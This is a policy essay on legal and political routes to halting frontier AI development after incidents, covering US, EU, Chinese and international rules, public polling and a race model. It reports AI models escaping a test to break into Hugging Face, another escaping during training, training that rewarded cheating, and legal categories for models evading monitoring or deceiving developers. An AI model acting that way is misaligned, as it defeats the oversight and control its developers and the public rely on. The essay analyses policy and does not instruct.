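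Roll Call describes AI as subject to state laws and "general purpose statutes". Some of those federal statutes are strong, but they were written for other problems, and the government would have to stretch them to halt training.

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets a president who has declared an emergency block transactions in which foreigners have an interest. It could help against a foreign company that bought stolen weights. It is poorly suited to stopping an American company from training its own model in an American data centre, because the threat behind the emergency has to come at least substantially from abroad.

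The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require companies to put government orders ahead of other work, and lets the president gather information about industry. In October 2023 President Biden issued an executive order that used the act to require developers of very large models to report their safety tests and how they protected their weights. President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025. A president could revive the reporting requirement, and the government would then at least learn more about weak security before a theft. It is much less clear that a president could use the act to stop a training run, because it was meant to increase production.

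The Communications Act of 1934 lets the president close facilities for wire communication during a war or threat of war. A lawyer might argue that this covers a data centre's connections, but Congress was thinking of telephones and telegraphs. Prosecutors can also charge people who break into computers. Prosecution works against a thief, as the Ding case showed for trade secrets, but the main offences require intent, and nobody at OpenAI told the models to attack Hugging Face. A prosecution would also punish someone after the fact, without stopping work.

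Officials can also pressure a company through its government contracts, or ask it to stop. The administration asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 in June, and OpenAI did. An informal request is quick and may be the most likely first step after a serious incident, but it works only if the company agrees.

### Reporting duties in California and New York

States acted before Congress. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The law does not let the state halt a model.

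The definition of an incident is narrower than the name suggests. It covers four things:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, if this results in death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning roughly one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage;
- loss of control of a model, if it causes death or injury;
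- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to produce such behaviour.

Under the first item, if a foreign intelligence service stole a developer's most capable model, the developer would not have to report the theft until somebody was hurt, and by then the state could do little. The law separately requires the developer to publish how it protects its weights, but the public might never learn that the protection had failed.

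New York's RAISE Act sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours and takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version legislators first passed in June 2025 counted the theft of weights as an incident if it gave evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt. Later negotiations with the governor brought the law much closer to California's. The earlier wording would have handled theft better, because the harm from stolen weights may come months later or in another country.

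American legislation typically sets high thresholds. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, found that the state bills it compared defined catastrophic risk as more than 50 to 100 deaths and more than $1 billion in damage. It also found that the heaviest regulatory approaches had failed while more moderate ones became law. The high thresholds are therefore partly a concession needed to pass any bill.

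### Who would decide, and what they could stop

Of the American proposals, the Kill Switch Act and Anthropic's October draft most clearly describe procedures for stopping a model. The European law is the obvious comparison because it is already in force.

| | AI Kill Switch Act | Anthropic's October draft | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through CISA | A federal judge in Washington, at the Commerce Department's request | The European Commission |
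| Trigger | A "covered incident" that has already occurred | A foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people | A breach of the developer's duties, or serious concern about a risk across the EU |
| What it can stop | Use of a model, up to a complete shutdown | Release or use of a model | Availability of a model in the EU |
| For how long | No limit in the bill | No reported limit | No fixed limit |
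| Appeal | To the Secretary within 48 hours; to a federal appeals court within 60 days | The company can contest the case before the judge rules | To the EU's courts |

Under the Kill Switch Act, the Secretary would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The order would have to be "proportionate", so officials might suspend some accounts instead of turning off the whole model. CISA would then check that the company had obeyed, by audit or on-site inspection if necessary. Disobeying could cost the company up to $20 million a day.

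A company could ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force meanwhile, and the request would count as refused if the Secretary didn't respond within five days. This process is harsh on a company that has done nothing wrong, but it is clearer than what Anthropic faced in June, when it received an unpublished letter and had to negotiate its way out. The Secretary would also have to explain the order to Congress.

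The Kill Switch Act applies to systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing to develop, and to companies that earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. CISA would have to update these definitions by rule within 90 days. That seems optimistic, since CISA's rule on cyber incident reports was still unfinished more than four years after Congress asked for it. A similar delay would matter less here, because the bill already contains starting definitions and the emergency power does not appear to depend on the rule.

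The orders listed in the bill cover running a model and giving people access to it, but do not mention training. A determined Secretary could argue that shutting down a system includes stopping its training, but it would be difficult to extend the order to a different model the company was developing. The bill also doesn't specify what a company must fix before the order ends. After Three Mile Island and at Los Alamos, regulators and managers at least had procedures for restarting.

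Anthropic's draft is more cautious about government power. Independent evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically examine each developer and its models. If they found an imminent risk of the required size, they would have 72 hours after finishing their assessment to report it. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or a model evading its developer's controls. The June framework had also covered automated AI research. *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by Deccan Chronicle, describes the same thresholds.

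The draft would also bar every other federal department, agency or officer from suspending a model's development, deployment or internal use. The Kill Switch Act would give DHS that kind of power, so Congress could not pass both as written without deciding which one prevails. Politico describes the judge's power as covering release and use, so the draft might leave no federal way to halt training.

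Anthropic had reason to want a judge involved, having lost two models for 18 days after a few phone calls. A judge would have asked the Commerce Department for evidence, and the jailbreak that Amazon reported probably would not have met the threshold. There is also a good public-interest argument for the change, since officials acting overnight can be wrong. The drawback is delay, because even though a court can act within hours in an emergency, someone must first assemble a case that a disaster is imminent.

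TechCrunch, as quoted by Bot Mutiny, raised two more objections. Developers may pay their own evaluators, and although the payment cannot depend on the result, an evaluator would still know that the developer was its customer. TechCrunch also thought the risks in the draft were fairly different from the hacking by AI agents that had worried the industry that year.

The FRONTIER Act would have a new under secretary at the Commerce Department oversee models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Large developers would have to publish a plan covering catastrophic risks, the security of their weights and their response to incidents, and the very largest would also have to hire licensed outside auditors. Like the other two proposals, the bill is aimed at deployment, and Politico reported that it would let the government stop the deployment of risky models.

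One bill, proposed by Senator Bernie Sanders, did address development directly. According to TechSpot, it would ban superintelligence, with prison sentences of up to 20 years for developers who break the rules. But this would be a lasting ban on one kind of system, regardless of any incident, and it seems much less likely to pass than the more modest bills.

### Would the incidents of 2026 have met the triggers?

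The Hugging Face break-in is the best available test for rules about escapes. To test rules about theft, suppose a company discovers from its logs that somebody copied its best model's weights three months ago, and nobody has seen the thief use them. The example assumes the company discovers the theft because no trigger in any law would work if the company never noticed.

| Rule | Hugging Face break-in | Silent theft of weights |
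|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Unclear, because it happened during a test | No |
| Anthropic's October draft | Probably not | Probably not |
| California's reporting duty | Doubtful | No, until it results in death or injury |
| EU reporting duty, with its code of practice | Probably | Yes, once the company finds out |

The Kill Switch Act covers four kinds of incident: a system or someone else interferes with an order to shut the system down; the system does something unintended that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in damage; it hides its abilities, intentions or actions from monitoring; or it pursues a goal its developer did not intend. The break-in did too little damage to count as the second kind, but it could plausibly count as the fourth.

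However, the bill excludes anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's models were taking a test. The sponsors sensibly did not want developers to face a shutdown for finding bad behaviour that they had deliberately provoked in tests. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a "controlled environment", so officials could argue that the exception ended when the models reached the open internet. OpenAI could answer that the attack was still part of "other structured testing", which the bill does not define. Either reading is possible, and a court might take months to choose between them.

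A second problem is that the research model behind most of the attack had no customers. The bill covers a company that sells access to "such technology" and earns a large income from it, which describes OpenAI but may not apply to a model OpenAI never planned to release. Congress could fix both problems with a few words, for example by covering any action a model takes on a system outside its test. The September escape is one reason it might want to. It happened during training, so the testing exception would probably not apply, but that model was also unreleased.

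The bill's 15-day reporting deadline would have made little difference in July, because OpenAI went public a day after connecting the attack to its models. It might have mattered earlier if the unauthorised internet use that OpenAI staff saw in late May had counted as a covered incident. OpenAI would then have had to report it to DHS by mid-June, several weeks before the attack on Hugging Face began.

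The break-in would meet the requirement about causes in Anthropic's draft, since the models evaded OpenAI's controls and carried out a cyberattack. The requirement about the size of the risk would be harder to meet. Politico noted that none of the incidents reported by October appeared to have caused widespread deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. The draft refers to risk, not actual harm, so the Commerce Department could have argued that the next attack might be far worse. But OpenAI had begun stopping the tests by the time anybody knew about the models, so it would have been hard to call a disaster imminent.

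The same word would be an obstacle after a theft. NotPetya makes it plausible that a stolen frontier model could threaten losses above the threshold. But months passed between the loss of the NSA's tools and the first big attack with them, and for most of that time nobody could have proved that an attack was about to happen.

The Kill Switch Act does not cover theft by people. Apart from rules on preserving and classifying models, it mentions access to weights only in the case of a system that obtains its own weights. California's duty would not apply to the theft, for the reason already given. It probably would not apply to the break-in either, unless the models' behaviour counted as deceiving OpenAI and showed a much greater risk of catastrophe.

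It may be reasonable that a theft does not trigger a shutdown, since the thief's copy would keep running. The lack of a duty to tell the government is harder to defend, because officials who knew of a theft could warn likely targets, ask other companies to check their systems, and look for the thief. Requiring a short, confidential report of any known theft of weights would be a small burden on companies compared with a halt.

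### Amodei's November proposals

On 30 November, Amodei published an outline for a federal law with five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in companies, a speed limit, and pacing the frontier. The speed limit is meant to prevent full *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves without human guidance.

This outline goes further than Anthropic's October draft because a speed limit would restrain development itself at all times, not only after an incident. The embedded evaluators would have the same kind of access as employees, so they might notice a problem that managers had missed or preferred not to report. In OpenAI's case, for example, an evaluator might have asked more questions about the model that went online in May. Amodei still rejects a pause, and the early outline would need much more detail before a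 court could enforce it.

Amodei's position on state laws also seems to have changed, or at least to be in tension with the October draft. He now wants federal law to be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", with states free to go further "in most areas". The draft would have overridden some state laws on disclosing risks, outside evaluation and reporting critical incidents, which are all central to California's law. The two positions are compatible if these subjects are exceptions to "most areas", but that reading is somewhat strained.

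Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agreed that federal law should leave states free to regulate frontier models, and supported Amodei's view that obeying a safety law should not protect a company from being sued for carelessness. But he thought even the standards Anthropic holds up as an example were "woefully inadequate", and that being in the race encourages others to race. Lawsuits give companies a reason to prevent incidents, though Mowshowitz and Amodei both doubt that lawsuits alone are enough.

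### Europe's power to recall a model

The EU AI Act places special duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, which it presumes to include any trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. These developers must assess and reduce serious risks, protect their models and the models' physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity, and report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay. A company that neglected the security duty could be in breach even if nothing had been stolen.

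A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, sets the deadlines. A developer has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for certain other serious harms. The code expressly counts the theft of a model's weights, including by the model itself, as a cybersecurity breach. This is the clearest duty to report stolen weights in any of the rules discussed here. It is less certain whether the code also covers an unreleased model that attacks somebody else, though GPT-5.6 Sol's part in the Hugging Face attack would make it hard for OpenAI to stay silent.

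Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, and require the developer to reduce a risk. If necessary, it can require the developer to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

CSIS points out that the European definition of risk is broader than the American ones and includes disrupted infrastructure, violations of rights and environmental harm. The Commission could therefore act on a smaller incident than Anthropic's draft would require. But a recall in Europe would not stop an American company from selling the model elsewhere or training its successor. The Commission also could not recover copies of a model whose weights people had already downloaded, though it could make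 companies stop offering it.

### China's emergency rules

China's rules also concentrate on services that reach the public. Since August 2023, companies offering generative AI to people in mainland China have had to follow rules on content and security. Regulators can suspend a service if the company refuses to correct a violation or if the case is serious. The rules do not apply to organisations that develop models without offering them to the public.

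China's reporting deadlines are much shorter than those in America or Europe. Under rules in force since November 2025, ordinary network operators have four hours to report a sufficiently serious cybersecurity incident, and operators of critical infrastructure have one. Seriousness depends on things like financial loss and the theft of important data, so a Chinese developer that lost valuable weights would probably have to report it. Four hours is too little time to understand what has happened, so the first reports presumably contain a lot of guesswork, but they reach the government while it can still act.

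In February 2025 the Chinese government also included AI safety in its revised national emergency plan, alongside more familiar dangers. The plan assigns responsibilities for responding to emergencies but does not include a procedure for halting AI research. The Chinese state could probably stop a domestic laboratory more easily than the American government could, because it has many informal ways to influence companies. But it has strong reasons not to, because Chinese companies are trying to catch up with American ones.

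### Proposals for an international response

On the same day as Amodei's essay, Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed that countries agree to keep humans in control of AI. According to the Prime Minister's Office, Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact". The compact would cover human oversight, independent checks, the disclosure of risks and incidents, and beneficial uses of AI.

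G20 agreements are political commitments, so the compact would not by itself let anyone halt a model. Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British AI law, which a parliamentary committee asked for in September. That order makes some sense for a country whose customers mostly use foreign models, but Britain could host an agreement on disclosing incidents before it had imposed a general duty of its own on AI developers.

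Nuclear power offers an encouraging precedent for disclosure. The Soviet Union was slow to tell its neighbours about the Chernobyl accident of April 1986. Within five months, governments had adopted one treaty requiring countries to notify others of an accident that could spread radiation across borders, and another on helping each other afterwards. Neither treaty shut down any reactor. Governments agreed on them quickly partly because they required so little of countries that had not had an accident, and the same could be true of a treaty on AI escapes.

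The United States and China took a smaller step in September 2026, when the White House agreed during a Chinese state visit to establish a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents and encouraged further cooperation. Amodei welcomed this. His plan combines coordination with China on safety with strict controls on chip exports, and he wants democratic governments to work with industry on the pace of development.

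A hotline could be very useful after an escape. If an American model broke into Chinese computers, officials in Beijing might assume the American government had ordered the attack, and a quick call could correct them. The call would be believable only if the American government already knew about the escape, which depends on companies detecting and reporting it. OpenAI did not know about the July attack until after it had ended.

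The hotline is much less suited to discussing theft. The American agencies made their accusations about distillation in the same month as the state visit. If an American company's weights were stolen, officials would have little reason to warn the country they suspected, since the thief could learn from the warning that the company had noticed.

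## The arguments over whether a worse incident would bring a pause

By early December 2026 no AI incident had led a government to halt development, but no known escape or theft had killed anyone or caused enormous losses either. Some people expect a worse incident to end differently. Their case has three premises:

1. A vivid incident would make the danger common knowledge.
2. The public already wants AI development to slow down.
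3. Proposals for slowing it are ready.

Sceptics reply that people would interpret the incident in different ways, that rivals would gain from a halt, and that attention would fade. Their case is much stronger than the other side's when it comes to thefts. The arguments are more evenly balanced for escapes, because a pause would at least deal with the source of the danger.

### Would people agree on what had happened?

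An executive or senator who privately worries about AI may keep quiet for fear of standing alone. A very public disaster could remove that fear for many people at once by making their worry common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows about it and knows that everyone else does too.

A mild version of this may have happened in 2026. On 12 September, after the summer's escapes, Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay calling for slower AI development. Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman later endorsed it, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026). Endorsing an essay requires little sacrifice, though, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI stopped all its work.

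People can draw different lessons from a warning shot because, almost by definition, the worst did not happen. One person concludes that it was a near miss, and another that the safeguards held or that the fault was a bug somebody has since fixed. The Hugging Face attack could be read either way, since the models broke into a real company but most of their actions failed.

*Will there be warning shots?* (2025), an online companion to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, takes this further. Yudkowsky and Soares want to halt frontier development because they expect superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, to kill everyone. They argue that any disaster people survive will almost certainly come from a much weaker system, so it won't necessarily turn people against building a stronger one. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological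 weapon, AI companies could blame the terrorist and say the world urgently needed better AI to defend against pandemics. If the terrorist had jailbroken the model, the companies could say a smarter model would have noticed.

Their main precedent is COVID-19. They thought even a small chance that a laboratory had caused the pandemic should have been enough to end gain-of-function research, yet in August 2025 it continued "largely unfettered" around the world. The American funding ban of July 2026 weakened that example, but it came more than six years after the pandemic began and did not cover privately funded research or other countries. The ban suggests that a disaster can lead to restrictions, though slowly and only when the politics are favorable.

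Yudkowsky and Soares also give an example that suggests an AI disaster could lead to a ban. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the United States overthrew the government of Iraq, which had little to do with the attacks, because some officials already wanted to. Politicians who already wanted to ban superintelligence could similarly use a fairly small AI disaster to do so. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that enough such politicians are in place yet.

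It may also be unclear whether AI was responsible. A pathogen designed with AI might look like a natural one. The evidence in a company's records could be spread over several accounts, or there could be none because the attacker used a downloaded model. After a cyberattack by a hostile state, people would probably be angrier with the state than with the software, and might want more AI for defence. A model's escape is easier to attribute because the developer's logs can show what the model did, but the developer holds those logs and has the most to lose from publishing them.

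A pause could also be hard to end. *Will there be warning shots?* cites the Apollo 1 fire of 1967, which killed three astronauts. NASA's engineers understood their spacecraft well enough to identify the probable causes, and six of the seven missions that later tried to land on the Moon succeeded. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AI companies cannot trace a model's bad behaviour to its cause in this way. That is a little too strong for the incidents of 2026, since OpenAI and Anthropic did identify open internet connections and training tasks that rewarded cheating as causes. But those faults were in the setup around the models, and fixing them took weeks. If nobody could find the cause of a more serious escape, governments would have to choose between a pause with no obvious end and a patch that might not work, and most would be tempted by the patch.

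### What the public wants

Most Americans thought AI was moving too fast before they had heard of any model escaping. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* reports that 59 per cent held this view in a Fox News survey in January 2026. The share was 63 per cent in February in Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*, and 71 per cent in May in an Economist/YouGov poll reported in Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026).

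In late September, two months after the Hugging Face attack became public, the figure was 64 per cent. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) gives a margin of error of 2.9 points for that poll, which AP-NORC conducted with 2,140 adults. The four pollsters worded their questions differently, so these numbers could hide a small shift, but they show no sign of a large one. The polls therefore support the premise that the public wants a slowdown, but they give little support to the idea that incidents create that wish, at least for incidents with few visible victims.

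CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that Americans preferred slowing AI development to stopping it, although most worried that models would act on their own to harm people. Supporters and opponents of a pause of a few months could both cite that poll, because such a pause falls between slowing and stopping.

The surveys disagree about how much Americans care about staying ahead of China.

- In an April survey by Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, a majority of voters preferred stricter rules even at the risk of losing America's lead.
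- RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* concludes that Americans care strongly about keeping a competitive edge over China.
- Pew Research Center (2026) asked about American leadership in late June. According to EMARKETER's *Americans doubt US AI leadership as China gains an edge in perception*, 43 per cent called it extremely or very important and 22 per cent gave it little or no importance.
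- In the September poll, about eight in ten adults thought it highly important for the government to keep AI under human control, and slightly under half thought so about competing with China. These figures come from Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*.

People can want both safety and a lead in the AI race, and their answers depend on whether the question makes them choose. When it does, they seem to favor safety, so the public seems to care less about the race than the government does. Ortutay and Sanders report that President Trump has opposed slowing down because China might gain an advantage.

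It is less clear that this opinion would force anyone to act. Only 31 per cent of adults approved of Trump's handling of AI, but 39 per cent trusted neither party to do a good job, and those who preferred one party were split almost evenly. So neither party could be confident that a pause would win it votes. In 1950, too, most Americans wanted to try for international control before building the hydrogen bomb, but Truman secretly ordered preparations for production.

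### Are the proposals ready?

Supporters of AI regulation were fairly well prepared by late 2026, judged by Kingdon's test of having a proposal ready. Anthropic, for example, had made a proposal in June on testing frontier models, and Amodei had promised substantial money to support it.

Almost none of the detailed proposals would halt development. In CNA's *Anthropic calls for pause of global AI development* (2026), Anthropic said a real pause would need major developers in several countries, above all America and China, to stop at the same time under rules everyone could verify. Inspectors from rival countries would have to find the large data centres and confirm that the chips were idle or being used for something else.

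Attention might fade before anyone can arrange this. Repeated incidents can also make each new one seem normal. In experiments by Rachit Dubey and colleagues, people took gradual climate change more seriously when they saw whether a lake had frozen each winter than when they saw a temperature curve. AI incidents in 2026 looked more like the curve, with dozens of small cases appearing over several months. But accumulated experience can also create an opportunity to change policy. OpenAI's broader pause in September fits that pattern, although a company can change its policy much faster than Congress can.

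### When warning shots led to treaties

If a pause has to be international, the most relevant precedents are crises that led countries to sign agreements. Comparing Chernobyl, the ozone hole, COVID-19 and similar cases suggests that agreement is much more likely when five conditions are in place beforehand.

| Condition | Chernobyl, 1986 | Ozone hole, 1985 | A serious AI escape |
|---|---|---|---|
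| A trusted international body | The International Atomic Energy Agency, which the Soviet Union had already joined | The UN Environment Programme | None with similar expertise and standing |
| A clear cause | One reactor | Chemicals that scientists had suspected since 1974 | Clear, if the developer keeps and shares its records |
| Harm across borders | Fallout over much of Europe | More ultraviolet light reaching people everywhere | Likely, since models act over the internet |
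| Compatible interests | Neighbours wanted warnings, and Soviet leaders were becoming more open | The main American producer had profitable substitutes | America and China each fear falling behind |
| A workable solution | Rules on notification and assistance | Substitute chemicals and a treaty framework | Reporting rules, but no agreed way to verify a halt |

The last column is a judgement about a future event, and the conditions are only a rough guide drawn from a few famous cases. Still, they explain some differences in response that the amount of harm does not. Fukushima received the same maximum severity rating as Chernobyl but led only to a non-binding international action plan. The pandemic agreement that followed COVID-19 took more than three years to negotiate, has no enforcement power and does not include the United States.

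The Chernobyl treaties did not stop anything, so the 1987 Montreal Protocol on ozone is a better precedent for a halt. It eventually cut the chemicals it covered by about 98 per cent from 1990 levels. Chemical companies could accept this because they had something else to sell, whereas frontier AI companies have no comparable substitute.

### A model of the race

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, the finance researcher Tan (2026) gives a mathematical reason to doubt that fear alone would stop a race. The model has two players, such as America and China, both close to *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. The first to deploy it is the leader, and the other is the follower.

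Let *V* be the value of safe AGI, π the probability that it is safe, *I* the leader's investment, and *S* the follower's share of the benefits. If the AGI is unsafe, a disaster costs each player *D*. The expected payoffs are:

Leader = (1 − *S*)π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*

Follower = *S*π*V* − (1 − π)*D*

The leader gets most of the benefits and pays for the investment. Both players suffer the same expected loss from a disaster, (1 − π)*D*, so it disappears when one payoff is subtracted from the other:

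Leader − Follower = (1 − 2*S*)π*V* − *I*

A player who compares only these two positions will go first whenever that difference is positive, however bad the disaster might be. Waiting does not protect the player, because the rival's AGI would destroy both just as surely.

Suppose AGI is worth 100 if it is safe, it has an 80 per cent chance of being safe, the investment costs 10, and the follower gets none of the benefits.

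| Cost of a disaster | Leader's payoff | Follower's payoff | Gain from going first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 to each player | 50 | −20 | 70 |
| 1,000 to each player | −130 | −200 | 70 |
| 1,000 to the leader, 100 to the follower | −130 | −20 | −110 |

Making the disaster ten times worse turns the leader's expected profit into a loss but leaves the gain from going first at 70. Tan calls this the "suicide region", where players race even though they expect a loss. In the last row, the disaster mainly harms whoever causes it, and a player would rather follow than lead. With these numbers, players prefer to follow once the follower's loss drops below 650.

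Tan proposes creating that imbalance deliberately. Developers would put up money before deploying AGI and lose it if they deployed without an independent safety certificate. The penalty would have to be twice *D* to make the leader as cautious as society would want. In the second row that is 2,000, or 20 times the value of the prize. Tan accepts that no player could afford this, but even a smaller penalty would help. Sharing the benefits would also help. If the follower received a quarter of them, the gain from going first would fall from 70 to 30.

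The result depends heavily on its assumptions, most importantly that the rival will deploy anyway. If both players could wait and each ended up with roughly zero, both would do far better than −130 and −200. Tan acknowledges an earlier RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which the players decide before the race begins and mutual restraint can be stable if the harm from a disaster would outweigh the advantage of going first. The two models therefore differ less in the danger they assume than in whether each side can still believe that the other will stop.

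Another assumption is that both players' systems are equally safe. If a player thinks its own AGI is 80 per cent likely to be safe and its rival's only 70, the gain from going first rises to 170 if a disaster means a loss of 1,000, and to 270 if it means a loss of 2,000. A frightening incident could then speed up the race, because each side would be more anxious to keep the other from winning. But if an escape lowered a player's confidence in its own system to 70 per cent while its confidence in the rival's stayed at 80, going first would be 40 worse than following. An escape at a country's own leading company may therefore encourage restraint more than one abroad would.

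Tan concludes that a warning shot will not slow the race unless it leads to new liability rules or a sharing of the benefits. That is a large exception, because optimists expect a disaster to bring just such rules. The model is a good argument against relying on fear, but it doesn't show whether politicians would change the payoffs. It also concerns a final, winner-takes-all deployment, so it has little bearing on pauses of a few weeks like those of 2026, in which the companies lost only a small part of their lead.

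### Amodei's condition

On 6 December 2026 Amodei said that the American industry should pause only as part of a global move that included China. AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026) quotes him as saying the chances of China joining are "very low", "but we should try". *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026) adds that he wanted the pause to be verifiable. In Tan's model, Amodei would choose the option in which both players wait, but only with proof that the other is waiting.

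He thought a slowdown was more realistic than a pause, with democracies restraining China through security and export measures and China limiting its own development because AI could threaten the Communist Party's rule. *美만 AI 개발 멈춰선 안 돼"⋯앤트로픽, 中 포함 국제공조 강조* (정, 2026), an article on the South Korean site iNews24, lists chip export controls, action against distillation, tighter laboratory security and talks on limiting military uses such as biological weapons among his proposals. He estimated that safety research would gain at least a year or two, although AsiaOne attributes that gain to a global pause and 정 attributes it to the wider package of measures.

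The export controls may make the pause harder to get. When Amodei called for slower development in September, the state-backed Global Times described his essay as a "Cold War playbook" aimed at China, The Straits Times reported. A government that thinks a proposal is meant to hold it back is unlikely to let inspectors into its data centres. Amodei could answer that China would have no reason to negotiate if it could catch up freely. That is a reasonable argument, but it doesn't remove the suspicion. His condition also means that Anthropic gives up nothing as long as China refuses.

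An incident could make a pause more likely if it gave the American and Chinese governments the same problem. An American model loose in the computer systems of Chinese hospitals and banks would do this better than one that attacked an American website. A theft by China would make a pause less likely.

### Theft and escape

A pause after a model escapes stops the work that caused the escape, but a pause after a theft leaves the stolen copy running and gives the thief time to catch up. If an escaped model has copied its weights to somebody else's computers, a pause would not shut down that copy either, although it could still keep the developer from producing a more capable model with the same fault.

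There is, however, a good argument for pausing after some thefts. Suppose a thief still has a way in and can take each new model six weeks after the company finishes training it. The company can then never be more than six weeks ahead of the thief, no matter how fast it works, so training a better model mainly improves what the thief can steal. If the company waits until it has fixed its security, it loses little ground to the thief and prevents the theft of a more dangerous model.

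This supports a limited pause by the victim alone. Other companies may have better security, and the victim could continue any work that did not create valuable new weights. It would still fall behind competitors that had no part in the theft, and it would need some way to know when its systems were safe. Amodei's decision in November to delay Anthropic's next training run was similar, except that he made it before any known theft.

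### A theft discovered six weeks late

Suppose a foreign intelligence service copies the weights of an American company's best model on 1 March. On 12 April an engineer checking old network records notices that one server sent out far more data than it should have.

| Date | Who probably knows | What they can show |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | The thief | |
| 12 April | A few security staff, then the company's executives | An unexplained transfer, perhaps through an employee's stolen login |
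| Late April | The FBI, intelligence agencies and a few White House officials, if the company tells them | That the weights are the likeliest loss |
| Summer | Perhaps the public, through a leak or a company filing | A suspected state, with little published evidence |

If the thief encrypted the data, the company could not read what had left. The size of the transfer would be a clue, since the company knows how much storage its weights fill, but a careful thief could have sent them out in small pieces. Identifying the state behind the theft would probably depend on intelligence sources that officials would not want to expose. Proving that the thief was using the model could be even harder. If a foreign model began giving answers much like the stolen one's, its makers might have the weights, or they might only have trained it on answers collected from the American model through ordinary accounts.

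Under the reporting rules already described, officials in Brussels could learn of the theft before some in Washington. A company with publicly traded shares would have less room for secrecy, because a rule the Securities and Exchange Commission adopted in 2023 gives it four business days to disclose a cybersecurity incident once it decides that the incident matters to investors. The Attorney General can delay disclosure on national security grounds. Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, so the rule is relevant to at least one frontier developer.

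Officials would have reason to ask for that delay, because announcing the theft would reveal to the thief what investigators had noticed and could embarrass the government and frighten the company's customers. But banks, hospitals and software companies could not prepare for attacks by the stolen model without a warning, and warning more of them would make the news leak sooner.

The company could close the route the thief had used, change its passwords and keep new models off the affected computers. These steps might interrupt training for days or weeks. The government could help with the defence, expel diplomats, prosecute anyone it could identify, impose sanctions, tighten chip controls, or try to sabotage the computers running the stolen copy. It could also ask the company to pause. An order for every American developer to pause would have a weak legal basis and would be hard to justify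 when the thief had already had the model for six weeks.

The most likely result is therefore a short, partial pause at one company and a mostly secret national response against the thief. Public pressure might come months later, if somebody used the stolen copy in a destructive attack. Attention would then be on the attack rather than the theft, and people would probably ask for retaliation and better defences before they asked American companies to pause.

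### The theft in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes a similar theft that is discovered much faster. In the scenario, Chinese spies steal the weights of Agent-2, the best model of a fictional American company called OpenBrain, in February 2027. A monitoring system detects the unusual transfer, the company tells the White House, and nobody seriously doubts that a state was responsible.

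The government tightens its control over OpenBrain's security. It also launches cyberattacks on the Chinese developer, but they do little damage. Both countries move military forces around Taiwan. OpenBrain keeps training, and within months it has a far more capable model.

A pause becomes a serious possibility only later in the story, when a whistleblower reveals evidence that one of OpenBrain's newer models is working against its developers. The scenario then splits into two endings, one in which the company and the government slow down to investigate and another in which they carry on because China is too close behind.

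The scenario presents theft as speeding up the race, and a model's own misbehaviour as giving people a reason to stop. It is informed guesswork written as fiction, so it adds little independent evidence. But its account of the theft is hard to dismiss as too pessimistic about a pause, because it assumes conditions that favour one. The White House learns of the theft almost at once and knows whom to blame, yet it still does not stop the training.
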